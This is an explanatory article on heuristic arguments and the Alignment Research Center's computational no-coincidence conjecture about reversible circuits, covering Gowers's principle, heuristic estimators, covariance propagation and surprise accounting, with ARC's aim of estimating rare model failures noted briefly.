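# Heuristic arguments and the computational no-coincidence conjecture

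## Mathematical coincidences, circuits and short certificates

A heuristic argument supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, and further arguments can revise the estimate. The computational no-coincidence conjecture, from theoretical computer science, concerns the limits of such reasoning. Roughly, it states that if a circuit of a certain kind has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, then a short text can identify the structure in the circuit that accounts for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025. ARC is a non-profit that hopes to predict what neural networks will do by analysing their internals. This plan makes sense only if surprising behaviour in a computation has an explanation to find.

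### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians hold firm opinions about statements that nobody has proved. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) tries to explain where those opinions come from. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal. A number is normal if every block of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence, so each digit appears one time in ten and a block such as 137 appears one time in a thousand. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but nobody has even ruled out that its digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

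Gowers's case for the normality of π has two steps. If π were not normal, there would have to be some reason for the bias. And almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias plain within the first million digits, where no one has found any. When he wrote, 62.8 trillion digits were known, and no one had found a pattern in them. He grants that this falls far short of a proof. He generalises the first step into the no-coincidence principle: whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. On his account, a mathematician who calls a statement almost certainly true is judging how likely it is that a reason against it exists.

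The second step is weaker, because some reasons take effect only at very large numbers or very fine scales. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., so it looks like a whole number when computed to twelve decimal places. Number theory explains this by expressing the number as a series whose first two terms are 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny. This pattern breaks off after twelve places, whereas if π were not normal, a pattern would have to start only after trillions of patternless digits. Gowers finds it very hard to imagine what could cause that.

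Much depends on what counts as "outrageous". The six digits of π that begin at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of exactly that block was one in a million, yet it surprises nobody, whereas 000000 in the same place would have been startling. Gowers's rough test is that an outcome demands an explanation if it was very unlikely given prior expectations and also has a very simple description. A borderline case is the run of six 9s that starts at the 762nd decimal place of π. The chance of such a run so early is below one in a thousand, and Gowers calls it surprising, but not surprising enough to need a reason.

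The support for the principle comes from mathematical experience, and some doubt that this is enough. Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason "unproved and unprovable" and says most mathematicians take it for granted. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, suspects that the experience is selective. Mathematicians testify mostly about famous, briefly stated problems, and if they use the principle to decide what to work on, they will seldom encounter cases where it fails.

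### Proof, heuristic argument and induction

Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. A million random digits would contain 100,000 3s on average, with a standard deviation of 300, so a count of 110,000 would be about 33 standard deviations above the mean.

Someone reasoning by induction from the observed digits would expect about 11% of the next million to be 3s as well, but could not explain why. A proof would establish a statement beyond doubt, but how much it settles depends on the statement. Counting the computed digits already proves the figure for the first million, although it doesn't cover later digits or explain the surplus. A proof that the frequency of 3s tends to 11% would settle whether the surplus lasts. Someone with a heuristic argument would start from a definition of π, perhaps a series that generates its digits, and work out that 3s should be more common, leaving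 some steps as plausible assumptions. The conclusion might be that the surplus lasts forever or that it eventually disappears, as the run of 9s in e^(π√163) does.

Gowers's principle differs from induction, although the two often support the same conclusion. If the principle is right, the surplus of 3s has a reason, but nothing follows about the next million digits until someone finds it. If the surplus continued forever for no reason, predictions made by induction would be correct and the principle would be false.

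The reason does not have to be a proof. An example is Chebyshev's bias, the fact that odd primes are, in a certain sense, more likely to leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. The heuristic explanation is that a count that includes the squares of primes at half weight is evenly balanced between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves have to favor 3. When the Alignment Research Center cited this example in 2025, the only available proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

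Many heuristic arguments use probabilities to reason about things that are not random. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the online magazine Edge an example of a statement he believed to be true but unprovable: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. His reason was that the digits of a large power of two seem to follow no rule. Of the 9 × 10^(d−1) numbers with d digits, at most four are powers of two and at most two are powers of five. If reversing a power of two effectively gives a random d-digit number, the expected number of matches at length d is at most 8/(9 × 10^(d−1)). None of the 66 powers of two with up to twenty digits gives a match, and the total expected number of matches among all longer ones is below 10⁻²⁰. This is overwhelming support for Dyson's statement, but it would no longer hold if someone found a hidden relation between the two sets of digits.

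Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes, shows how a new argument can revise a heuristic estimate without invalidating it. The primes near a large number n have a density of about 1/log n, so a first estimate of the number of ways to write n as p + q treats "p is prime" and "n − p is prime" as independent events with that probability. If n is a multiple of 3, then for any prime p other than 3, n − p is not a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. If n is not a multiple of 3, about half of all primes p make n − p divisible by 3, and therefore not prime unless it equals 3. Multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. Gowers reports that, with corrections of this kind for each small factor, the formula matches computed tables remarkably closely. ARC uses the term "presumption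 of independence" for the starting point, in which one treats two quantities as uncorrelated until an argument shows how they are related.

### Circuits and verifiers

So far "reason" has had no exact meaning. DeDeo shows that one requirement must be brevity. If Goldbach's conjecture failed for some even number n with a thousand digits, one could prove the failure by going through every prime p below n and showing that n − p is not prime. That proof would have more than 10⁹⁹⁵ cases, so it would be valid but too long to serve as an explanation. DeDeo therefore proposes a weaker, more exact form of Gowers's principle in which the reason is a "reasonably efficient proof". ARC also wants reasons to be short, but does not insist that they be proofs. Stating either version takes some terms from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires.

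An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of its input. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it runs in polynomial time. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. With 100 switches, a machine that tried a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years. Similarly, a text counts as short if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the thing it describes.

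A Boolean circuit is a network of wires and gates. Each wire carries a bit, 0 or 1, and each gate computes its output from the bits on its incoming wires. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The wires never loop back. Many mathematical statements can be rewritten as statements about circuits. The Alignment Research Center gives Goldbach's conjecture as an example. The circuit reads numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. The conjecture is then that for every k above 1 there are p and q such that the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1.

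A circuit is reversible if every gate in it is a bijection, meaning that different inputs to the gate always give different outputs. A NOT gate is a bijection, but an AND gate isn't, because three of its four possible inputs give 0. A standard example of a reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third exactly when the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. Because every gate is a bijection, a reversible circuit on m bits permutes its 2^m possible inputs.

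A verifier V is a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a circuit and an advice string and either accepts or rejects. The advice string, which ARC writes as π (unrelated to the number), has polynomial length. It is given to V, so V does not have to find it.

### NP and coNP

A circuit with n input bits and one output bit is satisfiable if at least one input makes it output 1. Finding such an input may be very hard, but anyone who has one can quickly convince the verifier V by supplying it as the advice string. V runs the circuit on that input and accepts if the output is 1. If the circuit is unsatisfiable, no advice string makes this V accept. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions that work this way, with a short certificate exactly when the answer is yes.

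In coNP the roles are swapped, and a no answer has a short certificate. "Is this circuit unsatisfiable?" is a question in coNP, since a single satisfying input proves that the answer is no. A yes answer has no obvious short certificate, because it is a claim about all 2ⁿ inputs. For example, the conditions "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" all hold when x and y are both true, so stating those two values is enough to prove that the three are compatible. Adding "not x or not y" makes the conditions incompatible. Each of the four rules out a different one of the four possible assignments, so a proof that they are incompatible has to take account of all four conditions.

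Some unsatisfiable circuits have a short certificate. If the last gate is an AND whose inputs are a wire and its negation, pointing to that gate is enough. But nobody knows a form of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable circuit. Checking every input always works, but it produces an exponentially long record. If every unsatisfiable circuit had a short certificate that a single verifier could check, NP would equal coNP. This is because satisfiability is NP-complete, so any question in NP translates efficiently into a question about whether some circuit is satisfiable. Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes differ, though no one has proved it. Whether NP equals coNP depends only on whether short certificates exist, however hard they are to find, while the more famous P versus NP problem is about whether answers can be found as efficiently as they can be checked.

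A claim that something does not exist occasionally has a short certificate for a non-obvious reason. Gowers discusses the question of whether a number n has a factor smaller than k. Such a factor certifies a yes answer, while a no answer can be certified by the complete factorization of n into primes that are all at least k. The verifier multiplies the primes together and checks that each is prime, which a theorem of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena shows can be done in polynomial time. Because of the structure of the integers, the verifier does not need to search exhaustively for a smaller factor.

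Restricting to reversible circuits does not make such questions easy in general. Jordan (2013) proved in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* that deciding whether two reversible circuits made of Toffoli gates compute the same function is as hard as any problem in coNP. ARC's conjecture also concerns a universal claim, that no input to a reversible circuit behaves in a certain way, but the advice string only has to point out structure that could explain why the claim is true, without proving it.

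### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, and its current work as producing formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior. Its former project ARC Evals, which tested AI models, is now the separate organisation METR. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) notes that anyone can measure how often a language model solves randomly generated mathematics problems by counting its successes, but nobody can derive that rate by analysing how the model works. Counting is also of little use for failures so rare that they may never appear in a test. ARC therefore wants algorithms that take an explanation of a model as input and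 estimate how often the model will fail. People need not be able to understand the explanation, and ARC does not think it safe to assume that they could, since the structures that matter for safety may be beyond human understanding. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to the model, convert that structure into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

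## How a heuristic estimator turns arguments into numbers

Mathematicians judge heuristic arguments informally, and they can disagree about whether an argument is good. Formal proofs avoid this disagreement because a program called a proof verifier can check every step. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes looking for an equivalent program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate of the quantity.

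A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments, whereas a proof verifier can wait for a valid proof before accepting a statement. The estimator also has to combine arguments. One valid proof settles a question, but Alice may give a reason to think a statement true and Bob a reason to think it false, and a sensible estimate takes both into account. The estimator does not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates depends on the arguments that people or other programs supply.

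### Starting from independence

When no argument relates two quantities X and Y, the estimator applies the presumption of independence. Its default estimate for the average of their product is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E[X] is the average value of X. Any other estimate would assume a positive or negative correlation, with no reason to prefer either.

The main example in the 2022 paper is twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2, such as 11 and 13. The density of primes up to N is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent therefore gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, or about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so presuming independence again gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, which was unproven when the paper appeared.

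This estimate needs corrections for small factors, as the one for Goldbach's conjecture does. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The corrections for 3 and every larger prime lower the chance again, and the final estimate is about 32% above N/(ln N)².

Even a corrected estimate may be wrong by chance. The method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none or three would not be surprising. Overlooking a relation between the numbers is a more serious danger. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many with probability 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and the calculated probability accounted only for chance, not for this relation.

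Fermat's last theorem shows how much a new argument can change an estimate. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues presume that whether a number is a sum of the form aⁿ + bⁿ is independent of whether it is an nth power. Their first estimate of the probability that a solution exists is 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. For n = 3 it is 1, because the expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly. This last estimate is wrong because it treats solutions of different sizes as independent. An algebraic identity turns any solution of a³ + b³ = c³ into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

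Reversals like this seem to be rare. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The heuristic predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

The presumption also works outside number theory. For example, it can be used to estimate the probability that some 256-bit input to SHA-256 produces 256 zeros. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed circuit that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. If we go through the circuit one operation at a time and presume that the inputs to each operation are independent, essentially every intermediate value looks uniformly random. A given input then produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), which is very close to 1 − 1/e,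 or 63%. Arguments that shift the estimated frequency of zeros by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major advance in cryptanalysis.

Christiano and colleagues tested how widely such reasoning applies by sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument from the presumption of independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. They advise against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal estimator, it is hard to tell how often equally convincing arguments could support false conclusions.

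### Following a circuit gate by gate

Many arguments in number theory are specific to one problem, so the 2022 paper proposes circuits as a simpler place to study estimators. The task is to estimate the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Random sampling works well unless the fraction is tiny. Distinguishing a fraction of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but an argument from the circuit's structure can sometimes do so with exponentially less computation.

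The simplest algorithm goes through the gates in order and assumes that the inputs to each gate are independent. Each of the circuit's input bits is 1 with probability 1/2. If the inputs to an AND gate are 1 with probabilities p and q, the algorithm estimates that its output is 1 with probability pq. For an OR gate, the estimate is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The circuit (a AND b) AND (a AND c) takes three uniform random bits as input. The estimated probability that each inner gate outputs 1 is 1/4, and multiplying the two estimates gives 1/16 for the output gate. The true probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because both inner gates have a as an input. Whenever a AND b is 1, a is 1, so a AND c is 1 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

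A shared input can also make the estimate too high. In one three-input circuit from the paper, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each earlier gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64. The true probability is 16/64, because the two gates share an input and agree more often than independent gates would.

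The same method applies to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply real numbers. Christiano and colleagues call it mean propagation. It estimates the mean of a sum as the sum of the means, which is always correct, and the mean of a product as the product of the means. The product rule fails when a circuit squares a random number. If z has mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the mean of z × z as 0, but the true mean is 1.

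Covariance propagation corrects this by also keeping track of how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is zero if they are independent, and the covariance of X with itself is its variance. When a gate multiplies y and z, two rules apply:

- The mean of yz is E[y]E[z] + Cov(y, z). This is exact if the inputs to the formula are.
- The covariance of yz with any other value w is E[z]Cov(y, w) + E[y]Cov(z, w). This is a guess that leaves out any interaction among all three values. It would be correct if y, z and w were jointly normal, meaning that they followed a multidimensional bell curve.

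For bits, AND is multiplication, so we can try these rules on the example with a shared input. Let u be a AND b, and let v be a AND c.

1. Each input bit has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and different input bits have covariance 0.
2. The mean of u is 1/2 × 1/2 + 0 = 1/4. Its covariance with a is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and its covariance with c is 0.
3. The mean of v is also 1/4. The covariance of u and v is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/16.
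4. The mean of the output is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8.

This answer is correct, but the method is still approximate. Its rule for variances, which also assumes a normal distribution, gives the output a variance of 18/256. The true variance is 28/256, because the output is 1 with probability 1/8. If the circuit continued, this error could affect the estimates for later gates.

A circuit with n gates has about n² pairs of values, and most of their covariances may not matter. In the sparse version of covariance propagation, an argument is a list of pairs worth tracking, and the estimator sets every other covariance to zero. With an empty list, the estimate for the example is 1/16. Adding the pair (u, v), the pair (u, a) and the variance of a to the list accounts for the input that u and v share, and raises the estimate to 1/8. To combine several arguments, the estimator merges their lists.

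### What a good estimator should do

A method can produce numbers and still be a poor estimator. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good one should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
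- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The last two properties are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

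Linearity rules out some natural estimators. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds it has. Let A and B be bits whose definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The best bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they sum to 1, but their estimates sum to 2, which violates linearity.

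Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, extends covariance propagation to groups of three or more values. It has every property except respect for proofs, and an example using only covariances shows how it fails. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the covariance be 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z. If nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z, the estimator sets it to 0 by default. The estimated mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, even though a square cannot be negative.

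Replacing negative estimates with 0 would discard information already incorporated into the estimate, and a simple version would break linearity. A better default for the missing covariance in this example is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z are both closely tied to Y. The estimate then becomes 0.42. This kind of repair is computationally feasible for covariances, but the authors knew of no such repair for interactions among more values that avoided an exponential slowdown.

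*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024), a doctoral thesis, gives a polynomial-time estimation algorithm for circuits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates for the two circuits obtained by fixing one input bit to 0 and to 1. The algorithm collects the linear constraints established by the supplied proofs, such as that one circuit outputs 1 at most half the time or that two circuits output 1 equally often. It adds the constraints that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed, then finds numbers that satisfy all of them. Usually many sets of numbers satisfy the constraints, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Linearity and respect for proofs are therefore not enough to single out a reasonable estimator.

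Neyman proves that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while also guaranteeing that its probability estimates lie between 0 and 1 for every circuit. The class PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. If P = PP, counting a formula's solutions would be possible in polynomial time, which complexity theorists do not expect.

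The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with OR. The choice of which variables to negate becomes extra input bits, so one large circuit covers every such formula with the same variables in the same places. Each clause fails in one case out of eight, so the large circuit outputs 1 on exactly (7/8)^k of its inputs. The estimator receives a proof of that and 8k short proofs, each showing that the circuit outputs 0 whenever a particular clause fails in a particular way.

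By linearity, the estimates for all inputs on which a clause fails in a given way must average 0. None can be negative, so every one is 0. On the remaining inputs, the circuit outputs 1 and the estimates can't exceed 1. The overall average must be (7/8)^k, so each of these estimates must be exactly 1. The estimator is therefore correct on every input. By linearity, its estimate for any single formula must then equal the exact fraction of assignments that satisfy it, so an efficient estimator would be an efficient way to count solutions.

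An efficient estimator must therefore give up one of these properties, at least for some circuits. An estimator that sometimes gives values outside the range from 0 to 1 can still be informative. Neyman tested a method of this kind on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses. The method starts from (7/8)⁵ and makes a separate adjustment for each variable's pattern of negations. Its estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true fractions.

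A valid argument can move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator starts with 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to skew the estimate can look for such arguments. For some infinite sums with patternless signs, revealing only positive terms can push the estimate as high as they like, and revealing only negative terms can push it as low as they like. Letting two opposing sides take turns doesn't always help, because one side may have more effective terms to reveal.

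The 2022 paper accepts that cherry-picked arguments can make an estimate unreliable. It takes the view that the severe failures are confined to badly behaved quantities such as these sums. It adds that if cherry-picking could keep the estimates of ordinary quantities from converging, the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in question.

### Unpredictable errors

A further requirement is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) bases this requirement on the principle that a rational person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

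One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without information about the digits, a heuristic estimator gives each an expected value of 4.5, so it estimates the sum as 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has a proof for every digit, its estimate equals the true sum, 78. Before it receives the first proof, its estimate of what its output will be afterwards should still be 90.

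In general, let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a subset of Π. The property of iterated estimation is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator given only the smaller set of arguments should predict that seeing the larger set would not change its estimate on average. It may not use the additional arguments to make this prediction, even though they appear in the expression. The formula is modeled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of any other quantity from the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the other estimate.

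These equations are of limited use in finding an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that returns its current estimate whenever the quantity to be estimated is its own later output. This rule wouldn't improve the program's estimates of anything else. Even the simplest case of the equation contains the estimator's own code, so it does little to determine what the estimator should return for a simple input.

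Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a second version in 2024 that avoids self-reference. It requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a specified distribution of similar problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. They tested this version on two problems. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for the expected product of jointly normal variables is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. The second problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs. Linear regression on three predictors gave an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned a negative number for a matrix of positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided that mistake but was not accurate. They concluded that this version was unlikely to succeed, which left the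 principle without a satisfactory formal statement.

### Measuring how much an argument explains

The definition of a heuristic estimator allows one that runs a circuit on random inputs and counts the results. Such an estimator may be accurate, but it gives no reason for its answer. Banning randomness would not rule out sampling, because a deterministic program can choose inputs that are effectively random. Sampling works just as well on a circuit scrambled to hide its structure, so the estimate cannot be based on that structure.

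Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in what they call deductive estimators, which work forward from the definition of the circuit. They could not formally define the difference between deductive and inductive reasoning in their 2022 paper, but sums illustrate it. If one term of a sum is larger than expected by 1, a deductive estimator raises its estimate of the whole sum by 1. Someone reasoning inductively would look at a thousand randomly chosen terms, see that they all equal 7, and conclude that nearly all the unseen terms are 7 as well.

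Deductive arguments also differ in how much they explain. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs can prove that a circuit always outputs 1, but each check seems to succeed by coincidence, so the original coincidence is as puzzling as before. As a first attempt, the 2022 paper scores an argument by the logarithm of the fact's probability given the argument, minus the argument's length. It predicts that a better formula would replace length with some measure of how surprising the argument itself is.

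The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* develops this into a method that measures surprise in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. A good explanation makes the total surprise small, where the total is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains in the fact given the explanation. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no features that happened to fit for no apparent reason.

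The worked example is a circuit with eight input bits. Both halves of the circuit read the same eight bits, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
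| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs has a 50% chance of being 1. An OR gate outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs, so noting that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation and reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to 0.415. The NOT gates in the circuit's two halves match up in 15 places, in a pattern that makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree. Including this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation and raises the chance of a 1 to 78.125%, which reduces the total surprise by slightly more than 15 bits.

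The last seven bits record that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes each half the negation of the other. For any input, one of the halves therefore outputs 1, so no surprise remains. The Alignment Research Center had built the circuit by generating one half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two, so any further structure could only have arisen by chance.

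The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but the method does not require one. For a good hash function, the best available explanation may treat the output as random. A lookup table can also count as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The bit counts depend on someone deciding what counts as a separate coincidence, which is easy for 15 matching places in a small diagram but much harder in general.

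### Short arguments for surprising circuits

Neyman uses deductive estimation to restate Gowers's no-coincidence principle for circuits. In this version, if a circuit behaves surprisingly, such as by outputting 1 far more often than a naive estimate suggests, there is a short deductive argument that explains why. If the circuit outputs 1 on every input, the argument only has to make this plausible, not prove it. For most circuits that do not always output 1, no such argument should exist. Without this condition the principle would be trivial, because an estimator that rated this behavior plausible for every circuit would satisfy it.

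This version of the principle requires only a program that decides whether an argument makes one particular property plausible, rather than an estimator that returns a sensible number for every quantity. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center used this approach, replacing the estimator with a verifier V and the argument with an advice string. The center describes finding a suitable V as a step toward formalizing heuristic arguments.

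## The conjecture and how its wording was chosen

### The statement

A reversible circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. As the Alignment Research Center words it, the computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
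- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The first condition requires V to accept every circuit with property P. The second lets V accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably true even if the length of π has to be proportional to the size of the circuit, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture does not require the advice to describe any structure, so a verifier that accepted the right circuits for some obscure reason would also satisfy it. ARC acknowledges that the wording is imperfect in this respect.

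A "random" circuit has to be drawn from some distribution. ARC suspects that the choice of distribution matters little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well, but it specifies one for concreteness. The circuit has n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three, and each group gets a gate chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits.

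When n = 1, the circuit is a single gate. Four of its eight inputs end in 0, and P holds if the gate sends all four to outputs that end in 1. This is true of 4! × 4! = 576 of the bijections, or one in 70. In each, the last output bit is the opposite of the last input bit, which explains why P holds.

The same explanation works for some larger circuits. Suppose each gate acting on a particular wire among the last n either copies or flips that wire's bit, regardless of the other two bits, and the number of flips is odd. If the input ends in n zeros, this wire starts at 0 and finishes at 1, so the circuit has property P. The advice string can specify the wire, and V can confirm the claim by checking the n² gates that act on it. ARC uses an even simpler example, a circuit that flips every bit.

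### How unlikely property P is

To estimate the chance of P, ARC treats the circuit as a random permutation of all strings of 3n bits. The first 2n bits of an input are free, so 2^(2n) inputs end in n zeros. Each of them has a probability of 2^(−n) of producing an output that ends in n zeros, which we can call a hit. The hits are almost independent of each other, so the probability that there are none is roughly

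(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The expected number of hits is 2^n. For n = 10, that is 1,024, and the probability of getting none is about 10^(−445).

This calculation also shows why the circuit has 3n wires. A permutation reaches every possible output, including those ending in n zeros, so the property has to restrict the inputs too. With only 2n wires, 2^n inputs would end in n zeros, each with a probability of 2^(−n) of being a hit. The expected number of hits would be one, and about 37% of random permutations would have the property by chance.

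Because there are many circuits, P is outrageous only if it is so unlikely that chance would not produce it in any of them. A small probability for one circuit is not enough. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should be true by chance, and nobody should expect a reason for each.

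We can check this by counting the circuits in ARC's distribution. There are (3n)!/(6^n × n!) ways to divide 3n wires into n groups of three, and 40,320^n ways to choose the gates for a layer. Multiplying these two numbers and raising the result to the power n² gives the number of circuits. Multiplying that by e^(−2^n) gives the number of circuits that should have P by chance.

| n | Number of circuits | Probability of P for a random permutation | Expected number of chance cases |
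|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^21,300 | 2^(−1,500) | 2^19,800 |
| 15 | 2^75,800 | 2^(−47,300) | 2^28,500 |
| 16 | 2^92,700 | 2^(−94,500) | 2^(−1,800) |
| 17 | 2^112,000 | 2^(−189,100) | 2^(−77,100) |

The expected number first falls below one at n = 16, or at n = 17 if we count circuits as different when they list the same gates of a layer in a different order. The gap then widens quickly, because the exponent in the second column grows only slightly faster than n³, while the exponent in the third doubles each time n increases by one.

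The conjecture covers circuits of every size, including those outside ARC's distribution. If the number of gates is polynomial in n, chance cases disappear once n is large enough. They reappear at roughly 2^n gates or more, but this is not a problem for the conjecture, because V's time limit is polynomial in the size of the circuit and V therefore has time to try all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. V can also try every relevant input when n is 15 or less, since there are at most 2^30 of them.

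### How rare it is among actual circuits

Far more circuits have P than the estimate suggests, because a circuit made of n³ small gates is not a random permutation. Of the 40,320 possible gates, one in 35 either copies or flips the bit on a given wire regardless of the other two bits. The chance that all n² gates on the wire do this is 35^(−n²), and in half of those cases the number of flips is odd, so the probability of P is at least ½ × 35^(−n²). For n = 16 this is about 2^(−1,314), compared with 2^(−94,500) for a random permutation. More than 2^91,000 circuits of this size have P, although we would expect none by chance alone. ARC believes that all such circuits have some special structure, even if it is less obvious than a flipped wire.

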